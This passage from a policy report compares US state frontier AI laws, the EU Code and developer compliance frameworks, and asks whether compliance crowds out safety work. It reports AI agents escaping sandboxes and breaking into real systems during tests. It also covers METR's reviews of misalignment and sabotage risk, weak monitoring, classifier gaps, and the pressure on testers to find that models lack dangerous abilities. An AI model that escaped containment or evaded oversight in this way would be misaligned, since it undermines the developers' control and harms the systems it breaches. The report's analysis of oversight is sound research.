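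The difference also affects how the laws treat real incidents. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, described this as one of several containment failures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that summer. If an escape injures nobody and does less than catastrophic damage, it fits the current state definitions only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls and thereby materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The original RAISE Act would have been much more likely to cover such an escape.

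The amendment strengthened New York's law in some ways. It lowered the threshold for the harms the law counts from 100 or more people to more than 50, added a dedicated office, and required public reports on new models. Because the original law never took effect, the amendment didn't relieve any developer of a duty it was already carrying out.

Aligning New York's law with California's reduces the work of mapping one to the other, but New York did this mainly by dropping duties that California didn't have. Several of those duties required substantive safety work. Someone who opposes a patchwork of laws because it distracts safety teams should count the loss of those duties as a drawback of harmonisation.

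Even the duties that survived may not change much at the leading companies, which published frameworks before any law required them. California's legislature acknowledged these voluntary frameworks in SB 53 but complained that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. But a binding framework makes it harder for a careful company to quietly abandon its promises.

### Models used only inside the company

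The three state laws don't require a public report on a new model until the developer deploys it, which they define as making it available to a third party. A developer can therefore use a powerful model internally for months, or indefinitely, without publishing that report.

Some requirements still apply to internal use. The framework must explain how the company assesses and manages the risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and regulators receive quarterly summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. What regulators receive therefore depends on how often and how thoroughly the company has promised to assess that risk. California lets the developer set a different reasonable schedule by writing to the state, while New York's office has to agree to the change. All three states exempt the summaries from public records laws.

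The original RAISE Act, by contrast, defined deployment to include using a frontier model, with exceptions for training, development and evaluation. A company that used a new model in its own finance department would arguably have deployed it, and would have needed safeguards in place first. But the original act did not require quarterly summaries. The amendment therefore gave New York regular information about internal use but removed a ban that might have prevented the riskiest kinds.

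The EU's Code requires safety measures and incident reporting throughout a model's life, including before release. It requires a full model report before the developer puts the model on the market, so a model that never reaches the market doesn't need one. Under all four regimes, the public therefore gets its main account of a model at release, when the company may already have relied on it for months.

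This gap would matter most if AI systems took over AI research. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report by a team led by Scott Singer, calls this a new challenge that California will have to respond to. Most of the activity would happen inside companies, and three months between summaries is a long time if each model is helping to build the next.

### What regulators can check

Carnegie's team describes SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law. Companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies check what they say. The team supports this approach but says that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's incident reports, and another has moved to Anthropic.

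So far, California has relied much more on trusting AI companies than on checking what they say. SB 53 doesn't give the state a right to inspect a model or repeat a test. A company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. It must keep the full version for five years, but the act has no procedure for officials to request it. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and a false statement isn't a violation if the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

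Employees may therefore be the best source of evidence that a company isn't doing what it claims. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors every quarter. New York's RAISE Act has no section on these protections or reporting channels.

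The Illinois audits should add a more regular check. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must have experience with people who understand frontier model safety, and may not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't tie the payment to the result. The audit covers the framework, the model reports and the internal-use summaries, but not the separate sections on incident reports and whistleblowers. A company could pass with a framework that committed it to very little, because the auditor checks compliance with the framework, not whether the framework is good enough.

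The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Access to a model lets officials test a developer's claims directly instead of asking for more documents.

There is little public evidence yet of how well these requirements work. California's incident reports are confidential, and its first anonymised summary is due on January 1, 2027. New York's follows in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Until California publishes its summary, if no incidents become public, outsiders can't tell whether there were none to report or companies didn't report them.

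LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* found that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The company has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about what the EU's reporting duty covers may be part of the reason. Both events happened after the duty began but before the Commission could enforce it, so they are a poor test of its new powers. But they suggest that a short deadline achieves little when a developer can doubt whether an incident must be reported.

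## The documents OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers wrote in response

OpenAI and Anthropic each responded to the new laws by writing a separate compliance document and keeping its older safety policy. Each company now has two public accounts of how it manages severe risks, with different definitions and lists of risks. Comparing them gives some idea of which changes the laws made to the companies' practices and which they made only to their documents.

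### Two documents at each company

OpenAI's 20-page *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's safety framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the fuller framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires. When OpenAI (2026) released it on May 28, it described its older Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new document applies parts of that approach to specific legal duties.

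Much of OpenAI's new framework matches California's legal terms to the EU's. It uses "systemic risk" to cover both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic ones, and explains that its "Model Report" is what California calls a "Transparency Report". It also merges the two lists of risks. Its entry for cyber offence follows the EU's broader version, and its entry for loss of control includes California's list of crimes a model might commit by itself. A company that works this way can probably cover another similar law by editing a few definitions.

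Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect. The company said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It rewrote the voluntary policy in February 2026, and the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". Anthropic will use separate documents where legal requirements go further or differ.

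Each company also defines catastrophe differently in its two documents. OpenAI's compliance framework repeats California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It mentions only "fatalities", but its wording leaves room for other severe harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set much higher thresholds of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" and declines to adopt any legal definition.

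An attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under California's law but would probably not meet either voluntary definition. This may matter less in practice than it seems, because a test of whether a model can help a novice make a known pathogen is useful whether the pathogen would kill 200 people or 200,000. The lists of risks differ more than the definitions do.

| Risk | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI's compliance framework (May 2026) | Anthropic's voluntary policy (July 2026) | Anthropic's compliance framework (as described in July 2026) |
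|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three tiers | Two thresholds | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | Listed, threat models under research | No threshold | Covered |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Three tiers | No threshold | Covered |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Three tiers, within loss of control | Threshold | No separate entry |
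| Loss of control | Long-range autonomy under research | Three tiers, partly "exploratory" | Threshold for misaligned systems | Covered |
| Harmful manipulation | Absent | Listed, "exploratory", no tiers | No threshold | Covered |

The table relies on the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of OpenAI's April 2025 categories and on Anthropic's summaries of both its documents on its transparency page. OpenAI's compliance framework is firm on risks the Preparedness Framework already tracked and tentative on the rest. For loss of control, OpenAI calls its tiers exploratory except for AI self-improvement, which it already tracked. So the law added risks to OpenAI's list, but the detailed thresholds mostly came from the company's earlier work.

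### Why the companies kept the documents apart

The separation may spare safety staff from legal drafting. If every new statute changed the policy that testers work from, the testers would have to keep revising their definitions to suit lawyers. OpenAI instead has its legal department decide which updates the compliance framework needs and oversee them. For incidents, staff similarly use a response plan whose definitions are "optimized for operational decision-making", and someone checks afterwards whether the law requires a report.

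Anthropic has described one case in which its own rule took time from better safety work. Its first policy called for a comprehensive assessment after three months of improvements to a model. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing". This is close to crowding out, although the teams spent the time on repetitive tests rather than paperwork. California's summaries of risks from internal use follow the same three-month interval. They need only cover assessments that the company makes anyway, so they shouldn't recreate the problem unless a company starts running tests just to have something to report.

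A less flattering explanation is that compliance text has little to do with the decisions it describes. OpenAI has reused some of its text. The Future of Life Institute's summary of how OpenAI identified risks in 2025 lists OpenAI's own research, academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. OpenAI's compliance framework contains nearly the same sentence, with the European Commission added.

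The Code lists security topics that developers must cover, including "insider threats" and "security assurance". OpenAI's section on security uses four of them as headings, in the Code's order. Under these headings it describes encryption, access controls, staff screening and security certifications, which a company with large corporate customers would probably need anyway. Matching these measures to the Code's topics probably took little work.

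Both companies also seem to make release decisions through their older processes. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews test results under the Preparedness Framework, also advises on risk under the compliance framework. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessments that the voluntary policy requires. Neither company's announcement of its compliance framework mentions a release that the framework changed or delayed.

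Legal exposure may be another motive. A company can be fined for breaking promises in its SB 53 framework, so a cautious lawyer would keep ambitious goals out of it. When Anthropic endorsed the law, it argued that the law would keep companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition grew. Separating its voluntary policy from its compliance framework limited most of that protection to what the framework contains. Anthropic issued five versions of the voluntary policy between February and July 2026. It made these changes openly and publishes a list of them, but it can revise a voluntary policy more freely than a legal one.

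Anthropic has done some work to reduce risk that none of the frontier laws specifically requires. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for such discoveries. The target date was January 1, 2027. The company built an automated system, compared it with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards that ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal complete on October 6.

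A compliance document that changes no decisions also doesn't interfere with the people who make them, so both explanations can fit the same facts. They lead to different predictions when a law requires something that the company's own policy lacks.

### Harmful manipulation as a test

Harmful manipulation is on the EU's list of risks but not on California's. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its original Preparedness Framework but dropped that category in April 2025. The EU's Code is the most likely reason the risk returned a year later in OpenAI's compliance framework, which covers influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

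OpenAI did little more than list manipulation as a risk. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories but is "still in the early stages" of an approach to this one. It argues that monitoring after release will often work better than testing a model beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on fake accounts and an audience that a laboratory lacks. But a laboratory can measure how persuasive a model is, which would help the company decide how much monitoring it needs.

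Under the framework, OpenAI reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" to decide whether a remaining risk is acceptable, but manipulation has no tiers. The fuller framework that OpenAI must send to the European AI Office may explain how OpenAI decides in that case, but the public can't check.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, went further in its written framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and organises these risks around capability thresholds. The framework appeared weeks after the Code began to apply, so the Code may have influenced it, but Google could also have added manipulation because of its own research. Either way, the framework shows that a developer can write a threshold for manipulation, but not whether the threshold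 affects releases. The institute's list of results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released before this framework, covers weapons, cyberattacks and AI research but not manipulation.

Anthropic's treatment of manipulation resembles OpenAI's. Its December 2025 announcement listed the risks in its compliance framework without mentioning manipulation. By July 23, 2026, ten days before the Commission could start enforcing the rules, Anthropic's transparency page included it. The framework may already have covered manipulation when the announcement left it out, but the change is consistent with Anthropic having written the framework for California and then extended it for Europe. Anthropic's voluntary policy still has no threshold for manipulation.

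Anthropic handles much of the actual problem through rules for customers. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company reported that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It gathered its bans on such campaigns into one section. Anthropic says it had already prohibited the activity, so the section clarifies an old rule. The company attributes the section to misuse it had observed, not to the Code.

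On this evidence, the Code has set a shared minimum standard for naming the risk of manipulation, but not yet for testing it. The result at OpenAI fits the view that compliance text has little connection to decisions better than the view that it protects safety work, because there is little sign of new safety work on manipulation to protect. A manipulation test in a future system card that cites the Code as the reason for the test would be good evidence to the contrary.

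### Practices that trace back to a law

Several other practices in the documents match legal duties. It is harder to tell whether the law caused them, because companies rarely state when or why a practice began.

| Practice | OpenAI | Anthropic | New or relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident plan | Response plan, followed by a legal check on reporting | Compliance framework covers incident response | The reporting step is probably new |
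| Reports on internal use | Covers "some cases" involving evasion of oversight | Public Risk Reports include some internal models | OpenAI's scope follows the law; Anthropic's reports are voluntary |
| Whistleblower channel | No section in the compliance framework | Anonymous reports, with quarterly updates to the board | Part of Anthropic's voluntary policy, though the interval matches California's |
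| Outside evaluators | "May" seek outside input | Works with METR and government institutes | Mostly relabelled |
| Report on each new model | System cards, plus a legal report that it considers updating every six months | System cards | Relabelled, except probably OpenAI's six-month check |

OpenAI's incident plan requires investigators to find the root cause and work on a longer-term fix, which any competent security team would do without a law. The laws add the task of comparing each event with several legal definitions, and OpenAI draws the information for the report from the same investigation.

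Anthropic promises more on internal use than the state laws require. If it decides that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The state laws require only confidential summaries. Anthropic's promise depends heavily on its own judgment of the risks.

The whistleblower channels don't exactly match the law. California protects reports of catastrophic danger and of violations of SB 53, while Anthropic describes its anonymous channel as one for reporting violations of its voluntary policy and has a separate forum for general concerns. OpenAI may well have a channel that meets California's requirements, since the law doesn't require its framework to mention one.

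Outside evaluation is easier to check because the Code recommends giving evaluators twenty business days of access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days, half the recommended time, before the model's release in September. METR worked under an unpaid agreement, called its evaluation preliminary and did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. Other evaluators may have had longer, and the Code exempts some models from outside evaluation.

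Companies have also accepted outside scrutiny that the laws don't clearly require. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents they use internally could start operating without the company's control. Meta took part despite having refused to sign the Code, so its refusal doesn't necessarily mean it opposes outside evaluation in general.

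Anthropic's voluntary policy also calls for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures. Illinois will require a similar audit from 2028. Anthropic specifies that its review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the Illinois law may change little at Anthropic beyond making the review a legal obligation. It would change more at a developer that has never hired an outside reviewer.

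### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Mistral

The other developers' documents varied widely when the Future of Life Institute compared several of them with the Code in November 2025. Google DeepMind required a review of the safety argument before release. It tied its security to levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, but did not specify the measures because it expected them to change. One of its early-warning thresholds for cyberattacks had led it to test Gemini 2.5 Pro more often and speed up work on safeguards.

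Meta's framework gave examples of safeguards but no fixed set. The framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, described safety training and filters only in general terms, and the institute found that these safeguards didn't correspond to xAI's own risk thresholds. The institute found no public framework from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

These findings are a year old and the companies have released new models since, so the findings are most useful as a baseline. If legal rules raise the minimum standard, xAI, which signed the Code's safety chapter, should show more change than Google because it started further behind.

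Microsoft published its own framework in February 2025, before the Code was final, and later signed the Code. The French developer Mistral signed too. The Code could matter more for a company without a detailed public policy than for OpenAI or Anthropic, because such a company has less existing material to relabel.

### What METR could judge from Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders rarely get to compare a developer's public account with its internal one, but METR did so in the autumn of 2026 for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document from August. Anthropic publishes these reports under its voluntary policy, and they contain far more than a framework required by law has to. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses some of the less flattering disclosures, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

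In the section on misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging work in high-stakes settings. It supports this with eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that training is very unlikely to have produced severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if it had.

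METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined this argument in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions.

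Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A conclusion based on limited abilities also becomes less reliable as models get stronger.

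The review also shows how redaction can mislead. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could have come away with too high an opinion of the monitoring, even if every sentence was true. Someone judging a developer from a 20-page legal framework has much less information.

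METR got more access for its next assessment, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published the assessment in November as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. One way to cross that threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress.

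According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report described the speedup as "not yet" a factor of two, while its private report called it "plausible" that the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference is small, but Anthropic's policy calls for stronger precautions at a factor of two.

The extra access came with more secrecy. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

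Even a candid internal document can be wrong. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security content, points to an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it revised its past assessment of that risk to be less favourable. A reviewer could not have found the problem by reading the company's description of how the classifiers were supposed to work.

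Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, but for this risk nobody can yet say with confidence which results would be good enough.

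Preparing evidence for outsiders can still reduce risk. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Staff came across the missed set because METR needed the transcripts themselves. If a regulator had asked only for a summary of the three known incidents, Anthropic could probably have provided an accurate one without discovering the fourth.

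## Safety staff and priorities inside AI companies

As of December 2026, no public survey, time-use study or testimony appears to give figures for how safety staff at frontier developers divide their time between testing models and documenting compliance. The crowding-out hypothesis therefore has not been directly tested at these companies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has provided the closest thing to testimony. In February 2026 he wrote that safety-minded employees often do much of the work that such policies create. He argued that a policy demanding enormous effort for a modest gain in safety may divert them from what should be their top priorities. He did not say how many hours this work took, and Anthropic had imposed the policy on itself. But he had worked on it full time for about a year, and his account matches the crowding-out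 hypothesis almost exactly.

### Headcounts, budgets and vacancies

The indirect evidence is weak, and much of it is older than the laws. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at the company working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one former employee's count, and it probably leaves out the staff who block misuse or secure the company's computers. It also doesn't show how the remaining 16 spent their time.

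AI developers don't regularly publish the share of their staff who work on safety. Even if they did, the figures would be hard to compare, because one company might count an engineer who filters spam as safety staff while another might count only researchers.

Announced budgets are also an unreliable measure of safety effort. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much.

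Job advertisements show what a company is willing to pay for. In December 2025, days before California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. So it was still recruiting for work on reducing risk. But the job was not new, and one vacancy doesn't show the balance between researchers and compliance officers.

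It would be useful to count AI companies' vacancies for compliance officers and for safety testers before and after a law took effect, but nobody seems to have published such a count. The results would also be hard to interpret, since a company might hire compliance officers to protect its testers' time.

Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of safety work because AI now does some of it. In its October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). A team could therefore shrink and still run more tests. Anthropic also warned that a misaligned model could undermine the research it was doing, so somebody has to check its work. If the same few experts also have to check the company's submissions to regulators,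 they could run out of time to do both well, even as the total amount of testing rises.

### What Anthropic told investors about compliance

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must describe the risks to its business in a filing called an S-1. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 do this, according to Nolan. If compliance were taking up so much of its safety teams' effort that it threatened the company, investors might expect to read about it there.

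*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes passages on regulation from the filing, in which Anthropic treats compliance as a business cost. Anthropic says the rules it campaigns for "could increase our compliance burdens" and could also limit how it develops and releases products or slow its growth relative to competitors. In those passages, it doesn't estimate this cost or mention safety staff losing time to compliance.

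That omission is only weak evidence against the idea that compliance work crowds out safety work. Lawyers write risk factors to protect a company from shareholders who might later say they weren't warned. If a few testers spent a day a week on forms, the share price might hardly change even if the effect on safety were large.

Anthropic also told investors that regulators have used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than less transparent competitors face, and could do so again. A company that describes its risks candidly may therefore have to answer more questions than one that publishes a vague document. If this happens often, mapping work will fall most heavily on the developers that disclose the most, and cautious legal departments will have a reason to disclose less. However, the quoted passage gives no example, and Anthropic has an interest in appearing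 to be penalized for its honesty.

Much of Anthropic's legal work has little to do with frontier safety laws. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists a court case over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the possible return of export controls, and possible antitrust scrutiny of its deals with companies such as Amazon and Google. Using the size of Anthropic's legal department to measure compliance would count work on these matters too.

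Anthropic also doesn't seem short of money for compliance staff. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and took in $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If complying with every frontier law took 100 extra people at $500,000 each a year, the annual cost would be $50 million, or about 0.3% of that quarter's revenue. Anthropic could pay this without dismissing any testers, though the new staff would still take up some of the testers' time.

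In the filing, competition is a more obvious threat to safety work. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up AI development. In his reading, the company also plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but slow down only if the whole industry does. All of this would be true even if no government had passed an AI law.

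### Team changes before and after the laws

Several of the best-known cuts to safety teams happened before any frontier AI law applied. The table includes cases from three companies but isn't a complete list.

| Date | Change | Reason given or reported | Frontier rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team | Moving staff closer to product development | None |
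| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team | Both leaders had left, one complaining about priorities | None |
| October 2024 | OpenAI disbands its AGI Readiness team | Its leader left for more independence and freedom to publish | None |
| April 2025 | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has cut some safety testing from months to days | Competition | None |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbands its Mission Alignment team | Routine reorganisation | EU Code, SB 53 |
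| February 2026 | The head of Anthropic's safeguards research resigns | Pressure to set values aside | EU Code, SB 53 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | Competitors, unclear thresholds and politics | EU Code, SB 53 |

The EU's Code began to apply in August 2025 and SB 53 in January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws don't apply yet, so they could have influenced these decisions only if companies prepared for them early.

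Compliance filings are very unlikely to have taken resources from OpenAI's Superalignment team, because nobody yet had to write them when OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Companies do prepare early, and OpenAI's lawyers were surely reading drafts of the EU's AI Act in 2024, since lawmakers had been negotiating it since 2021. But the specific documents came much later. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for SB 53, on December 19, 2025, 19 months after the team was dissolved, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

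Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, instead blamed product work for crowding out safety. On leaving, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The April 2025 report on shorter testing fits the same explanation, since the newspaper's sources attributed the change to pressure to release models ahead of rivals.

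Competition doesn't explain everything in the table. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, wanted to publish more freely and to work on problems that affect the whole industry. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had about seven people, whose job was mainly to promote the company's mission to employees and the public, so disbanding it may not have reduced testing.

The three changes in February 2026 came after SB 53 took effect, so their timing doesn't rule out compliance as a cause, but none of the people or companies involved publicly blamed compliance. Mrinank Sharma, the departing head of safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote about constant pressure to set aside what matters most.

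Public resignations are a skewed sample, because people who quit over serious safety fears have a reason to speak publicly, and those who quit over paperwork probably leave quietly. The timeline therefore shows that competition and product launches can shrink safety teams without regulatory pressure, but paperwork could still be wearing down the remaining staff without any public sign of it.

### How Anthropic's own rule changed its safety work

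Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a rule changing priorities inside a frontier developer. It shows how a rule can affect a safety team when the company treats it as binding. But it is a single voluntary rulebook that Anthropic wrote and can rewrite, so it can't show what happens when several laws overlap.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It promised that if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would put stricter safeguards in place, called ASL-3. If it couldn't do so in time, it would pause development and release.

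Anthropic (2026) described this as "an internal forcing function" when it released version 3 of the policy on February 24, 2026. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed increasingly accurate classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material and block it. It switched the safeguards on in May 2025.

Karnofsky believed that without something very like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions. Researchers gave the classifiers priority largely because of the policy. Engineers also had to build the classifiers into the product and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to handle customers who complained about wrongly blocked questions or wanted exemptions, and outside companies that sold access to Claude had to run the same checks.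 These people had different managers and were busy with other things. The policy made it clear to all of them that the company's leaders wanted this done, and the executive responsible for the policy took part in decisions that could have weakened it.

Writing about the safeguards also helped. In May 2025 Anthropic produced a report for its board and the public explaining why it thought it met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that gathering the information in one place made the biggest weaknesses easier to see. Afterwards, when colleagues proposed loosening a safeguard, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

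The effect on security was less clearly good. The policy led Anthropic to invest more in security and to concentrate on protecting its models' weights, including by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky welcomed the extra investment but worried that this focus had left less effort for duller improvements that would protect the company against many kinds of attack. He wrote that even the classifiers might not have deserved all the effort they received. Total safety work went up, but some of it may have been misdirected because a rule covered one danger and not another.

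### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

The policy worked less well for dangers further ahead. For more capable models, it appeared to require protection against theft by government hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without stopping development, possibly for years.

This gave the company a bad incentive. Its testers might think there is an even chance that a new model has crossed one of the higher thresholds. Declaring that it had would force the company to stop and fall behind competitors, whereas work could continue if they decided that the evidence was insufficient. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he was judging his own employer, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president.

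Ambiguous tests made the pressure worse. Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though it also couldn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results remained unclear, and developers release stronger models before such trials end.

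Version 3 removed the promise to pause. It turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and it introduced the company's regular risk reports and its roadmap of non-binding safety goals. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research institute, compared the old and new versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and found that the company had kept all its existing safeguards but weakened its promises about future ones.

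Anthropic attributed the change to the unclear thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. It did not cite the burden of complying with other rulebooks. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, before the EU's Code or SB 53 applied to anyone. Overlapping laws are therefore a poor explanation for the most prominent retreat from a safety commitment so far.

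The lesson for lawmakers in his account is that the policy worked best where the goal was difficult but achievable, as with the classifiers. Where the goal looked impossible, staff had a reason to argue that the rule didn't apply yet. The California, New York and Illinois laws probably create little pressure to make that argument, but only because they let developers set their own thresholds and so avoid any that would be hard to meet.

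### The objection that Anthropic broke its promise

Many critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise. One recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees, asked about an apparent breach of an earlier promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities, had described the policy as binding the company. Others said people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to work at Anthropic or support it. In their view, a commitment that a company can cancel when it becomes burdensome was never a commitment, and employees who said otherwise had won the company undeserved trust.

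Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a firm promise. But he pointed out that the policy had always allowed for revision, and that revising it had taken a year of hard work. The policy's second version also contained what Williams and Freund call an "escape clause", which said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

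Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they preferred. They still thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return.

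Their argument is persuasive only if a real pause was never likely. They already believed it wasn't, but someone who thought the old policy had a fair chance of stopping a dangerous release would see a much larger loss. The company has shown that it will sometimes give up a lot for a principle. In the same month, according to Nolan, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

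Either way, the episode shows that a voluntary rule is weak when it conflicts with the company's main business. Anthropic built the classifiers even though they took time and annoyed some customers. But it removed the pause rule, which could have made it lose its place among the leading developers, before it ever had to pause.

### Whether a legal duty strengthens safety teams

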